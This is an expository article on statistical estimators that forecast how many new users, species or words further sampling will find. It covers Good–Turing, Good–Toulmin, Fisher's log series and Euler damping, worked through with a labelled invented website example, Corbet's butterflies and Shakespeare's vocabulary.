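# Forecasting how many new users will appear: unseen-species and capture-recapture estimators

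## The forecasting problem and the data it starts from

Unseen-species estimators are statistical methods for predicting how many new kinds of thing further sampling will find. The name comes from ecology, where the things are species, but the same methods work for words in an author's writings, variants in a genome and people using a website. Wildlife researchers use closely related methods, called capture-recapture estimators, to estimate the size of a population from how often the same animals reappear.

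On a website, the problem tends to come up in an A/B test, an experiment in which a company randomly splits its users between two versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. Suppose an experimenter has seven days of data and must decide whether to run the test longer. Stopping now may leave too few people to detect a small effect. Continuing takes time. It also keeps exposing users to a version that may be worse, as Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models*. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) advise running a test for at least one full week, to cover the weekly cycle, and then for further weeks. They also warn that the number of people needed differs by metric. For example, 100,000 users over two weeks might be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric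 but only a 3% change in another. So the experimenter wants to know how many more people a second week, or a third and fourth, would bring in.

A change to the checkout process matters only to visitors who start to check out. In Kohavi and Longbotham's example these are 10% of visitors, and Kohavi and Longbotham recommend analysing only them. The action by which a user enters the experiment is called a trigger, and the experimenter has to forecast first triggers. Repeat visits are a poor substitute for them. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), on tests at YouTube, shows that confidence intervals shrink at the standard rate when users come and go from day to day, but another week may help much less when most of the users are the same people returning.

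### Notation and a running example

The pilot period is the D₀ days already observed, and the follow-up period is the D₁ future days the forecast is for. The extrapolation ratio is r = D₁/D₀, so a seven-day pilot and a 21-day follow-up give r = 3. S is the number of distinct users who appeared in the pilot. U is the number of new users, meaning people who did not appear in the pilot but appear at least once in the follow-up. A new user may therefore have had an account for ten years.

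The frequency counts φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are the numbers of users who appeared exactly once, twice, three times, and so on. They add up to S. Knowing φ₀, the number of people who appeared zero times, would settle the question, but the data don't include it.

The following invented data set is small enough to check by hand. Over seven days, a service records 900 distinct users. A user "appears" once for each day they are active, so no user can appear more than seven times.

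| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users active on exactly k days (φₖ) | 500 | 180 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Users first seen on day k | 259 | 164 | 128 | 106 | 91 | 80 | 72 |

Both rows add up to 900. More than half of the users came on only one day, while 30 came every day. Multiplying each count in the upper row by its number of days and adding the results gives 1,810 active days, or about 259 users on an average day. Real logs are similarly lopsided. In REES46, a public shopping log covering 15.6 million people over seven months, Beraha and colleagues found that 49% of users were active on exactly one day and 74% on three days or fewer.

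### Three questions that sound alike

A forecaster may want to know how many new users will come in a stated period, how many users exist in all, including those who might take years to show up, or how likely it is that the next visit comes from someone new. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, thinks people sometimes confuse the first two, and separates them as "how much will we discover?" and "how much could one discover?" For example, the number of bugs that users run into by Christmas is smaller than the number the program contains.

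Formally, the questions differ only in how many further observations the forecast covers. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) treats the chance that the next observation is new as a forecast over one further observation, and the total as a forecast over infinitely many. However, the quality of the answers varies greatly.

The chance that the next observation is new is surprisingly easy to estimate. The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of users seen once divided by the total number of observations. To see why it works, take each observation out of the data in turn and check whether its user still appears in what is left. The user disappears only if that was their one appearance, so the share of such observations is a fair guide to how often a fresh observation will be new. In the running example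 it is 500/1,810, or about 28%. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 5/(n − 2) for n independent observations, whatever the population looks like. With n = 1,810 that is a typical error of no more than about five percentage points, and a sharper bound that they credit to Robbins brings it down to about 2.4. (Active days are not quite independent draws, since a user can have only one per day, so these figures are a guide.)

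The total number of users is hard to estimate, because any number of people who visit once in a century could be missing from a week of data. Orlitsky and colleagues note that work on this question has to assume that everyone's probability of appearing is above some minimum. Without that assumption, the data may support only a lower bound. For example, Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew beyond the 31,534 in his works and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more.

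A forecast for a stated period falls between these extremes. For small r it is nearly as reliable as the estimate of the next-visit probability, but as r grows it becomes increasingly subject to the problems of estimating the total.

### The Poisson model

Suppose that user i appears at an average rate of λᵢ times per pilot period, at random moments and independently of everyone else. The number of appearances then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. The chance that the user misses the pilot entirely is exp(−λᵢ). The follow-up is r times as long, so the chance of at least one appearance in it is 1 − exp(−rλᵢ). A new user has to do both. Summing over everyone in the population gives

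E[U] = Σᵢ exp(−λᵢ) (1 − exp(−rλᵢ)).

Nearly all of the difficulty comes from not knowing the λᵢ, and little from chance in the follow-up. Orlitsky and colleagues show that the variance of U is at most its expected value, so if the expected value is 400, the standard deviation is at most 20.

Using each person's count as the estimate of their rate, which is the obvious method, forecasts zero new users for any r. Someone who appeared twice gets λ = 2, and everyone who did not appear gets λ = 0. Gale and Sampson describe this as the large drawback of the maximum likelihood estimate of a species' frequency, which is zero for any species missing from the sample. The pilot holds no individual data on the people who will make up U, so any estimate of their rates has to come indirectly, from the users who appeared only a few times.

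The formula also shows which users contribute most to the forecast. For r = 1, the contribution per user is largest at a λ of about 0.69, where each user has a one-in-four chance of missing the pilot and then appearing. Much heavier users have nearly all appeared already. For r = 10, the peak moves down to a λ of about 0.24. Longer forecasts therefore depend more on users who appear less often, and these users are harder to learn about.

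Two hypothetical groups show how serious this problem can be. One has 1,100 people with λ = 0.1, and the other has 10,000 people, about nine times as many, with λ = 0.01. In the pilot, each group should produce about 99 users who appear exactly once. The first should also produce about five who appear twice, and the second perhaps one or none, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. In a follow-up as long as the pilot, the groups would bring similar numbers of new users, about 95 and 99. In a follow-up ten times as long, they would bring about 630 and 940.

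### Heterogeneity, exchangeability and closed populations

Users differ in how likely they are to appear on a given day, and this heterogeneity affects who arrives and when. Richardson, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Model for Online Activity Sample Sizes*, explain this by sorting users into groups with the same daily probability π of appearing. A group of N people supplies πN first appearances on day 1, (1 − π)πN on day 2, and so on. Suppose there are 100 enthusiasts with π = 0.99 and 10,000 occasional visitors with π = 0.01. Day 1 brings 99 enthusiasts and 100 occasional visitors, and day 2 brings one new enthusiast and 99 new occasional visitors. Because almost all the enthusiasts appear on day 1, nearly all later newcomers are occasional visitors.

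In the running example, a model that gives every user the same daily probability of arriving does not fit even the observed data. New arrivals drop by 37% from day 1 to day 2. Under this model, they would keep dropping by 37% a day, and day 7 would bring 17 people, but it brought 72. The model also implies a total pool of about 706 people, fewer than had already come.

Exchangeability is the assumption that the order of the days carries no information, so future days should resemble past ones. The falling counts in the lower row of the table are consistent with this assumption. Even when activity is the same from day to day, first appearances decline because more of the people active on later days have already been seen. The only people who can be first seen on day 7 are those active on that day alone. If the order of days is arbitrary, a seventh of the 500 one-day users, or 71, should fall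 there, and the table shows 72. The same reasoning applied to the other days reproduces the whole lower row to within one user.

By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeability lets us treat the days as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) bases its Bayesian account of the subject on this theorem.

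A closed population is one that nobody joins or leaves during the study, so everyone who first appears in week 2 already belonged to it in week 1 but happened not to visit. On a live website, sign-ups continue and habits change, so the assumptions of a closed population and stable habits are not strictly true, but they can be close enough to work with over a few weeks.

### Extrapolating at a constant rate

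The simplest forecast ignores all of this and assumes that new users will keep arriving at the same average rate. If 900 users came in the first seven days, it predicts another 900 in the next seven. In general, the forecast is U = rS, where U is the number of new users, S is the number seen so far, and r is the length of the future period divided by the length of the observed one.

The average overstates the current rate of arrivals because it includes day 1, when every visitor is new by definition. By day 7 the service was seeing 72 new people a day. In a closed population with stable habits, the expected number of new users cannot rise from one day to the next, because each extra day gives every user another chance to have appeared already. Week 2 should therefore bring at most 7 × 72 = 504 new users, apart from chance variation. The Poisson model gives a similar ceiling that is less sensitive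 to daily variation. Since 1 − exp(−rλ) is never more than rλ, and the sum of λᵢ exp(−λᵢ) is the expected number of users seen exactly once, E[U] is at most r times the expected value of φ₁. For week 2 this ceiling is about 500. The Good–Toulmin series of 1956 starts with the same term and then corrects it.

A forecast of 900 is therefore too high by at least 80%. An experimenter who needs 1,800 users in all and books one more week based on this forecast will need nearly two, even if arrivals level off at 72 a day. These numbers are invented, but arrivals also fall in real data. In the REES46 log, daily arrivals of new users average 190,000 on the first day of a window and about 60,000 by day 28, a decline that Beraha and colleagues call "incompatible with constant-rate models".

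### What the data record

Some services log every visit, some log only whether each user was active on each day, and some log only the day each user first appeared. An analyst can derive active days from visits, and first appearances from active days, but cannot do the reverse.

That limits the choice of method, because any estimator built on frequency counts needs something like the upper row of the table, and a service that stores only first appearances has just the lower row. Under exchangeability, some of the upper row can be recovered. Multiplying the day-7 figure by seven gives 504 for φ₁, close to the true 500. Multiplying the drop between day 6 and day 7 by 21 gives 168 for φ₂, against a true value of 180, but ordinary random variation in the two daily counts would give that estimate a standard error of about 260. With first appearances alone, it makes more sense to model the arrival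 times directly, as Richardson and colleagues do.

In an A/B test, a user typically first sees the new version at their first trigger, so the new version cannot affect the date of that trigger. It can, however, affect how often they return. Beraha and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the first-trigger record when the treatment is likely to change people's habits.

The choice between counting visits and counting active days is less obvious. Visit counts contain more detail, but three visits in one afternoon are hardly independent, and Eriksson argues that in data of this kind, independence is more plausible for days than for individual sightings. Day counts don't quite fit the Poisson model because they cannot exceed seven in a seven-day pilot, but the mismatch mostly affects frequent users. Someone with a 5% chance of appearing each day misses the whole pilot with probability 0.698,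 and the Poisson formula gives 0.705. For someone with a 50% chance, the true probability is 0.008 and the formula gives 0.030, but almost none of these people are left to arrive after the pilot.

Some estimators also depend on the order in which users appeared, so final totals are not enough to use them. Eriksson points out that one recent method therefore can't be applied to the oldest data set in the field, the butterfly counts that the naturalist Alexander Corbet brought back from Malaya in the 1940s, because only the totals are available.

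## 1943 to 1956: Corbet's butterflies and the Good–Toulmin estimator

In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 620 species. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) includes a table of how often he caught the rarer ones.

| Specimens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
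|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 118 | 74 | 44 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Specimens | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Species | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Here a species corresponds to a user and a specimen to an appearance, so φ₁ = 118 and φ₂ = 74. The table covers 501 species. Corbet caught the other 119 more than 24 times each, but once he had 24 specimens of a species he no longer collected every one he saw, so the exact counts for those 119 mean little.

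According to the statistician Bradley Efron, quoted by Orlitsky and colleagues, Corbet then asked R. A. Fisher how many new species he would see if he went back for another two years. The return trip would be as long as the first, so r = 1. The question doesn't appear in the 1943 paper, but the paper's formulas can be used to answer it.

### Fisher's log series

Corbet had already noticed that the number of species with k specimens in his catch was close to a constant divided by k, so about half as many species had two specimens as had one, about a third as many had three, and so on. This pattern can't also hold for the common species, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and would require infinitely many species.

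Fisher derived a version with a finite sum. He started from the Poisson model of the previous section, in which each species has its own rate λ. He didn't know the rates, so he assumed they follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over a gamma distribution gives the negative binomial distribution for the number of specimens per species. One of its two parameters grows with the size of the sample. The other, the shape parameter, describes the population and measures how similar the species' rates are. The rates are nearly equal when it is large and differ enormously when it is near zero.

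For the butterflies, the shape parameter was so small that Fisher couldn't distinguish it from zero. He therefore let it go to zero, leaving out the species with no specimens. The result is the log series:

E[φₖ] = αxᵏ/k.

Dividing by k is Corbet's rule, and the factor xᵏ, with x slightly below 1, keeps the total finite. As the sample grows, x moves closer to 1 but α stays the same, so α is a convenient measure of how rich in species a place is. The expected number of species in a sample of N specimens is α ln(1 + N/α).

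For Corbet's catch, α is about 135 and x is 0.997. The series gives 135, 67, 45, 33 and 27 species for the first five columns of the table, compared with the 118, 74, 44, 24 and 29 that Corbet found. He judged the differences over the whole table to be no larger than chance would produce.

The forecast follows from the formula for the number of species. Once N is much larger than α, doubling the sample adds α ln 2 species, or about 0.69α, however large the sample already is. For Corbet's butterflies, that is about 94 new species.

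The third author, C. B. Williams, had data that can test this kind of forecast. From 1933 to 1936 he ran a light trap for moths at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire. In an average year the trap caught 3,902 moths of 176 species, with α about 38, so a second year should have added about 26 species. Two years together averaged 211 species, 35 more than one year. The forecast did worse on capsids, a family of plant bugs that flew into the same trap. An average year yielded 28 species, and the series predicts about five more from a second year, which in fact added 12.

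Williams's explanation was that the years differed. Half of the 57 capsid species turned up in only one of the four years, compared with 19% of the moths. This violated exchangeability, which requires the second year's catch to be statistically like the first, and no one could have detected the violation from a single year's counts.

The log series also never levels off. Williams calculated that at the current rate the trap would need nearly 1,000 years to catch as many species as naturalists had recorded in Hertfordshire, and nearly half a million years to reach the British total. Fisher knew that the shape parameter could not be exactly zero, since the number of species is finite, but he set it to zero because he could not distinguish it from zero with the data. That is reasonable for describing a catch, but a long forecast depends heavily on this choice.

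### Good, Turing and the share of activity still unseen

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, tried to avoid assuming a curve for the rates. He objected that Fisher's log series fits Williams's moth counts well but gives quite the wrong value for Yule's characteristic, a standard measure of how unequal the species are in abundance. So a good fit to the counts doesn't guarantee that other quantities calculated from the curve will be right.

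Good's main formula, which he credits to Turing, replaces each count k by an adjusted count:

k* = (k + 1)φₖ₊₁/φₖ.

In the running example, the 500 users who came on one day get an adjusted count of 2 × 180/500 = 0.72. This is a forecast of how many days each of them will come, on average, in a second week. It is below 1 because some of them are infrequent visitors who happened to come in the first week. For users who came on two days, the forecast is 1.5.

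The formula becomes erratic at high counts. It predicts that the six-day users will come on 10.5 days of the following week, and that the seven-day users will not come at all, because nobody in the data came on eight days. Good therefore recommends smoothing the frequency counts first.

The total is less erratic than the individual adjusted counts. Multiplying each adjusted count by its number of users and summing gives 1,310 active days in week 2 from the 900 people already seen. If overall activity stays at 1,810 active days, the remaining 500 must come from people who did not appear in the pilot. This is another way to get the Good–Turing estimate of 500/1,810.

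So week 2 should contain about 500 active days by new users. The number of new users must be smaller, because some of them will be active on more than one day.

### Deriving the Good–Toulmin estimator

The missing correction appears in a 1956 paper by Good and Toulmin, and Efron and Thisted give a short derivation. It starts from the Poisson model's formula for the expected number of new users:

E[U] = Σᵢ exp(−λᵢ)(1 − exp(−rλᵢ)).

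The standard expansion of the second factor as a power series is

1 − exp(−rλ) = rλ − (rλ)²/2! + (rλ)³/3! − …

Multiplying by exp(−λ) gives

r · λ exp(−λ) − r² · λ² exp(−λ)/2! + r³ · λ³ exp(−λ)/3! − …

Apart from the powers of r, each term is now a familiar quantity. Under the Poisson model, λᵏ exp(−λ)/k! is the probability that a user with rate λ appears exactly k times in the pilot. Summed over all users, it is the expected value of φₖ. Therefore

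E[U] = rE[φ₁] − r²E[φ₂] + r³E[φ₃] − …

The unknown rates have disappeared. Nobody can observe the expected counts, but the pilot supplies an actual count for each, and substituting these gives the Good–Toulmin estimator:

U = rφ₁ − r²φ₂ + r³φ₃ − …

For Corbet's return trip, r = 1 and the forecast is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. The sum leaves out the 119 common species. At r = 1, each would add one if its count was odd or subtract one if it was even, so they should roughly cancel.

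Fisher's model gave 94. Putting the log series' expected counts into the Good–Toulmin formula also gives 94, so the two methods differ only in whether they use fitted or observed counts. Most of the gap between their forecasts comes from the number of species caught only once, which the log series predicts to be 135 and Corbet found to be 118. For Williams's average year of moths, the Good–Toulmin forecast is about 28 new species, slightly closer to the true 35 than the log series forecast was.

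In the running example, the forecast for a second week is

500 − 180 + 90 − 50 + 30 − 20 + 30 = 400.

The first term is the 500 active days that new users should contribute. The remaining terms reduce this to 400 people, who would be active for an average of 1.25 days each.

### Why the signs alternate

With r = 1, the estimate is the number of users who appeared an odd number of times minus the number who appeared an even number of times. In the running example, that is 650 − 250 = 400.

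If the two weeks are alike, each of a person's appearances is equally likely to fall in week 1 or week 2, like a fair coin toss. The number of heads in any series of fair tosses is as likely to be odd as even, so among everyone who appears at least once in the two weeks, about half should have an odd count for week 1 and half an even count. The even half includes people with a count of zero, who are missing from the pilot data. The number of people with odd counts minus the number observed with even counts therefore estimates how many people will appear for the first time in week 2.

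The argument doesn't need the Poisson distribution. Efron and Thisted make the same point for any r, but add that the pilot has to be typical of the whole period. Their example of a violation is a newly found body of Shakespeare's writing that consists entirely of business letters.

The coin-toss argument also shows a small flaw in counting active days. The 30 users who came every day have an odd count, seven, so they add 30 to the forecast, although people like them are almost never new. If the pilot had lasted six days, they would have subtracted 30. Counting individual visits instead would have given these users a mix of odd and even counts, and their contributions would mostly have cancelled out. The forecast of 400 is therefore probably a little high.

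### From one more visit to three more weeks

For a very short follow-up, r² and the higher powers are negligible, so the forecast is approximately the first term. If the follow-up is just long enough for one more appearance, r is 1/1,810 and the forecast is 500/1,810 of a new user, which matches the Good–Turing estimate.

Longer forecasts for the running example look like this. The ceiling is rφ₁, the limit that the previous section derived from the Poisson model.

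| Follow-up | r | Ceiling | Good–Toulmin forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1/7 | 71 | 68 |
| 3 days | 3/7 | 214 | 187 |
| 7 days | 1 | 500 | 400 |
| 10 days | 10/7 | 714 | 774 |
| 14 days | 2 | 1,000 | 3,720 |
| 21 days | 3 | 1,500 | 56,580 |

The forecast is sensible up to a week. At ten days it is already above the ceiling, and at three weeks it is absurd. Written out for r = 3, the series is

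1,500 − 1,620 + 2,430 − 4,050 + 7,290 − 14,580 + 65,610 = 56,580.

Each step up in k multiplies the weight by three, so the users who came most often dominate the result. The 30 users who came every day contribute 65,610, although they reveal the least about people who have not come yet. If one of them had missed a single day, the forecast would have dropped by 2,916, compared with two at r = 1.

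Orlitsky and colleagues prove that the error explodes even in a population of two equally common kinds, so heterogeneity is not the cause. Suppose a service has only two users, each of whom appears ten times per pilot on average. In about one pilot in 64, both will appear exactly ten times, and the forecast for r = 3 will then be minus 118,098 new users, when the correct answer is zero.

Under the Poisson model the estimator is unbiased at every r, and Orlitsky and colleagues note that no other estimator is. Its huge positive and negative errors cancel when averaged over many hypothetical pilots, but an experimenter has only one pilot, so the forecast can still be far off. Good and Toulmin proposed damping the later terms, and later authors developed this idea into usable forecasts for r above 1.

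### How good the forecast is up to r = 1

Eriksson shows that little improvement on the Good–Toulmin forecast is possible when the follow-up is no longer than the pilot. Let n be the expected number of observations in the pilot. For any population, the forecast's expected squared error is at most r(1 + r)n. No method can guarantee an error below rn, because even a forecaster who knew every user's rate could not predict which users would happen to appear. The forecast's worst-case error is therefore at most 1 + r times the best possible, and 1 + r is at most 2 for these follow-ups.

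For n = 1,810 and r = 1, these bounds correspond to typical errors of about 60 and 43 users. Each bound is for the population on which its method does worst, so a method that makes correct assumptions about a particular service could do better there.

Eriksson also proves that the estimator is unique under two conditions. The first is that when two expeditions visit places with no species in common, the forecast from their pooled frequency counts should equal the sum of their separate forecasts. Eriksson shows that only estimators that give each φₖ a fixed weight and add up the results satisfy this condition. The second condition is that the forecast should depend on the data and r, but not separately on the length of the pilot.

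For r up to 1, only the Good–Toulmin estimator meets both conditions and has a worst-case error that grows more slowly than the data. The worst-case error of any other estimator that meets both conditions grows as fast as it would if we always predicted zero new users.

The proof starts by doubling the length of the pilot and splitting every species into two that are each half as common. Each new species then has the same expected count as the old one, so an estimator that ignores the length of the pilot makes the same average error on it. There are now twice as many species, so the total bias doubles. Repeating the step makes the bias grow in proportion to the data unless the estimator is unbiased.

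The condition about adding forecasts seems hard to object to if the two populations are separate, but Fisher's method violates it, because fitting one gamma curve to the pooled data generally gives a different answer from fitting one to each population. The condition about the pilot's length is easier to give up, and Eriksson drops it for r above 1, where the estimator it singles out is useless.

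### A margin of error

Users of the estimator had lacked a well-founded prediction interval. Some estimated the whole population and then simulated further sampling from it, which, as Eriksson points out, comes with no theoretical guarantee. Eriksson's interval for r up to 1 needs only the frequency counts. The estimated variance of the forecast error is

V = φ₁r² + φ₂r⁴ + φ₃r⁶ + … + the forecast itself.

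The terms with φₖ measure the noise in the pilot counts, and the last term measures the noise in the follow-up. As the data grow, the error divided by √V approaches a standard normal distribution, so the forecast plus or minus 1.96√V should contain the true number about 95% of the time.

At r = 1 all the powers of r equal 1, so V is the number of users seen plus the number forecast, which in the running example is 900 + 400 = 1,300. Its square root is about 36, and the forecast is 400 ± 71. An experimenter who extends the test by a week should expect a total of between 1,229 and 1,371 users. For a single extra day the forecast is 68 ± 17. Shorter forecasts have smaller absolute errors but larger relative ones, because chance matters more when the numbers are small.

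The same calculation for Corbet, using all 620 species, gives 75 ± 52. Fisher's 94 is well inside that range, so Corbet's data could not have shown which estimate was better.

### People who appear together

The interval is valid only if each observation contains at most one individual. This may not hold for butterflies, because members of a species cluster and several species share the same patch of forest. Users can also arrive in groups, such as when a class logs in for a lesson.

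Grouping doesn't bias the forecast, but it makes the formula's margin of error too small. The forecast stays unbiased because its derivation adds up the users one at a time and doesn't require them to act independently. Suppose the 900 users in the running example were 450 couples who always came together. The forecast would still be 400 people, but the data would contain only 450 independent histories. The correct margin would be about ±100, and the formula would still give ±71.

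In general, Eriksson splits the expected squared error into the part that V estimates and an extra part that depends on how often each pair of individuals appears together. The extra part is never negative, so ignoring it can only make the interval too narrow. Eriksson gives an unbiased estimator of the extra part but finds in numerical trials that it seems too erratic to use. The extra part also has an upper limit based on the number of pairs first seen in the same observation. If such pairs are few compared with the number of individuals, Eriksson suggests treating the dependence between individuals as negligible.

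That rule could help with phone calls, where each observation contains two people, but not when each observation is a whole day on a website. In the running example, 259 users were first seen on day 1 alone. Over the week, about 140,000 pairs of users were first seen on the same day, counting each pair in both orders as Eriksson does. Using this number as the upper limit would widen the interval from ±71 to about ±740, which is wider than the forecast itself.

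If people come and go independently of one another, ±71 is still about right. It is too narrow if promotions or outages move many of them at once, and Eriksson describes finding a satisfactory interval for that case as an open problem.

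## 1976 to 1987: Shakespeare's vocabulary and forecasts beyond a doubling of the data

Twenty years after Good and Toulmin proposed damping the later terms, Efron and Thisted, two statisticians at Stanford, tested the idea thoroughly on the works of Shakespeare. They treated each distinct word as a species and each use of it as a specimen. The known works are the pilot, and the follow-up is any new work by Shakespeare that a scholar might discover. The known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. Shakespeare used 14,376 of these once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. Each distinct spelling counts as a separate word, so "girl" and "girls" are two species.

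The Good–Toulmin formula forecasts that newly found works by Shakespeare, if they were as long as all his known works combined (r = 1), would contain 11,430 words that he had not used before. The standard error is 178, the square root of 31,534, which includes only the noise in the pilot counts. Adding the noise in the follow-up, as Eriksson's interval does, raises it to about 207, still less than 2% of the forecast.

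Fisher's method gives nearly the same answer, 11,483, even though its fitted shape parameter is −0.395 and a gamma distribution's shape parameter must be positive. The formula for the frequency counts still works with that value and fits very well, predicting 4,305 words used twice and 2,281 used three times. The fitted model also implies an infinite vocabulary, with the number of new words growing roughly as r to the power 0.4. Efron and Thisted wrote, "The data agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail!" The model forecasts 57,704 new words for ten times as much new text, but its good fit at r = 1 is little reason to trust that number.

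### Euler's transformation

The undamped Good–Toulmin formula is no help at r = 10, where it multiplies the number of words used nine times by a billion. Efron and Thisted followed Good and Toulmin in applying Euler's transformation, an eighteenth-century technique for making alternating series settle down faster. It replaces r, which can be any size, by w = r/(1 + r), which is always below 1. Rewriting the Good–Toulmin series in powers of w gives

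U = wφ₁ + w²(φ₁ − φ₂) + w³(φ₁ − 2φ₂ + φ₃) + …

The numbers in the brackets come from Pascal's triangle, with alternating signs. In the running example, the first seven coefficients are 500, 320, 230, 180, 150, 130 and 130. For a three-week follow-up, r = 3 and w = 3/4, so the forecast is

375 + 180 + 97 + 57 + 36 + 23 + 17 = 785.

The undamped forecast was 56,580, and the Poisson model's ceiling was 1,500. For two weeks, the same seven terms give 618 instead of 3,720.

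All of the damping comes from stopping the transformed sum early. The transformation only rearranges the original sum, so adding up all of its infinitely many terms would give 56,580 again. In the running example, the trouble starts right after the seventh term, because the next two coefficients are 220 and 600.

### Averaging over where to stop

Stopping the original series early doesn't work. At r = 3, its running totals in the example are 1,500, −120, 2,310, −1,740 and so on, and no stopping point is clearly better than the others. But as Orlitsky and colleagues point out, the totals tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging several cancels much of the error.

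Efron and Thisted showed that a shortened Euler series is exactly such an average. Take the version with three terms. Toss three coins, each with a 1/(1 + r) chance of heads, and keep as many terms of the original series as there are heads. At r = 3 the chance of heads is 1/4, and the possible outcomes are:

| Heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27/64 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 1/64 |
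| Forecast from that many terms | 0 | 1,500 | −120 | 2,310 |

The average forecast is 652, the same as the first three terms of the Euler series (375 + 180 + 97).

A frequency count φₖ enters the sum only if there are at least k heads. Its new weight is therefore the old weight multiplied by the probability of at least k heads. With seven coins, the weights at r = 3 are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
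|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin weight | 3 | −9 | 27 | −81 | 243 | −729 | 2,187 |
| Probability of at least k heads | 0.867 | 0.555 | 0.244 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Damped weight | 2.60 | −5.00 | 6.58 | −5.72 | 3.13 | −0.98 | 0.13 |

The 30 users who came every day contributed 65,610 to the undamped forecast. Now they contribute four.

### Bias in exchange for variance

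Damping reduces the noise in the Good–Toulmin forecast but introduces a bias, which is easiest to see for very rare visitors. Someone who comes once in several years will appear in the pilot at most once, so the forecast accounts for such people only through φ₁. At r = 3 the correct weight on φ₁ is 3, but the seven-term version uses 2.60 and so counts only 87% of these visitors.

Using fewer terms makes this worse, but using more increases the noise again. The standard errors below come from Efron and Thisted's formula, which squares each weight, multiplies it by its frequency count, adds up the results and takes the square root.

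| Terms | Forecast for r = 3 | Standard error | Share of the rarest users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 17 | 25% |
| 3 | 652 | 43 | 58% |
| 5 | 745 | 73 | 76% |
| 7 | 785 | 117 | 87% |
| Undamped | 56,580 | about 12,500 | 100% |

The standard error ignores bias, so it isn't enough on its own to choose the number of terms. The one-term forecast has the smallest standard error but is almost certainly the worst of the damped forecasts, because its estimate of new users over three weeks is lower than the Good–Toulmin estimate for one week.

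For Shakespeare at r = 10, nine terms give an estimate of 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994, while nineteen terms give 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566. Efron and Thisted chose nine partly because the first nine coefficients of the transformed series were positive, while the next eleven were negative but indistinguishable from zero. They wrote that nine terms seemed at least as good as any other choice, but admitted that their criterion was vague.

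The ±3,994 greatly understates the uncertainty. At r = 10 the nine-term weight on φ₁ is 5.76 instead of 10, so the forecast misses 42% of the rarest words, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Efron and Thisted used linear programming, which geneticists later adopted for their own forecasts, and found that the counts were compatible with anywhere from 34,640 to 86,600 new words. They concluded that the data add very little beyond r = 10 unless one assumes a particular curve for the rates.

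They had no proof that the damped forecast would be close to the truth for any r above 1, and no rule for choosing the number of terms. Orlitsky and colleagues, who later provided both a proof and a rule, note that many researchers used the method in the intervening decades without either.

### A new poem

In 1985 Gary Taylor, an editor of the forthcoming Oxford edition of Shakespeare, announced that he had found an unknown poem attributed to Shakespeare, beginning "Shall I die?", in a manuscript in the Bodleian Library. Scholars disagreed sharply about it. In Time's article *Shall I Die?*, Edward Tayler of Columbia University called the poem "second-rate, hack work".

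Thisted and Efron used their 1976 counts to forecast the poem's vocabulary if Shakespeare wrote it, treating the poem as a small addition to his known works. They published the results in 1987 as *Did Shakespeare Write a Newly-Discovered Poem?*, and a blog post, *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021), reproduces the main tables.

The poem has 429 words, 258 of them distinct, so r = 429/884,647, or about 0.000485. Multiplying r by the 14,376 words that Shakespeare used once gives a forecast of 6.97 new words. The next term of the series would change this by only 0.001, so Euler's transformation was unnecessary.

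The poem should also reuse some of his rare words. For those he had used exactly k times, the forecast is approximately r(k + 1)φₖ₊₁, which is Good's adjusted count again, scaled down to the length of the poem. For words used once before, it is 0.000485 × 2 × 4,343, or 4.2. The forecasts and the actual counts, with some classes combined, were:

| Earlier uses by Shakespeare | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–99 | Total |
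|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 7.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Found | 9 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 10 | 21 | 47 | 118 |

The nine new words fit the forecast of 6.97 well. If the count follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, nine or more would turn up about 27% of the time. But the test is weak, because nine would be unsurprising for any author who averages between about 4 and 17 new words in a poem of this length. The total of 118 fits less well, at 2.4 standard deviations above the forecast.

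### What the poem test could show about authorship

To test how well such results identify an author, Thisted and Efron ran the same comparison on seven other Elizabethan poems, four by Shakespeare and one each by Ben Jonson, Christopher Marlowe and John Donne. The number of new words barely distinguished the authors. Given the total number of rare words in each poem, Shakespeare's habits implied 10.1 new words for Marlowe's poem and 7.1 for Jonson's, and the actual numbers were 10 and 8. Only Donne's poem stood out, with 17 new words against an expected 8.1. The total number of rare words was an even worse guide to authorship, since the totals for two of Shakespeare's own poems were further from their forecasts than the disputed poem's was.

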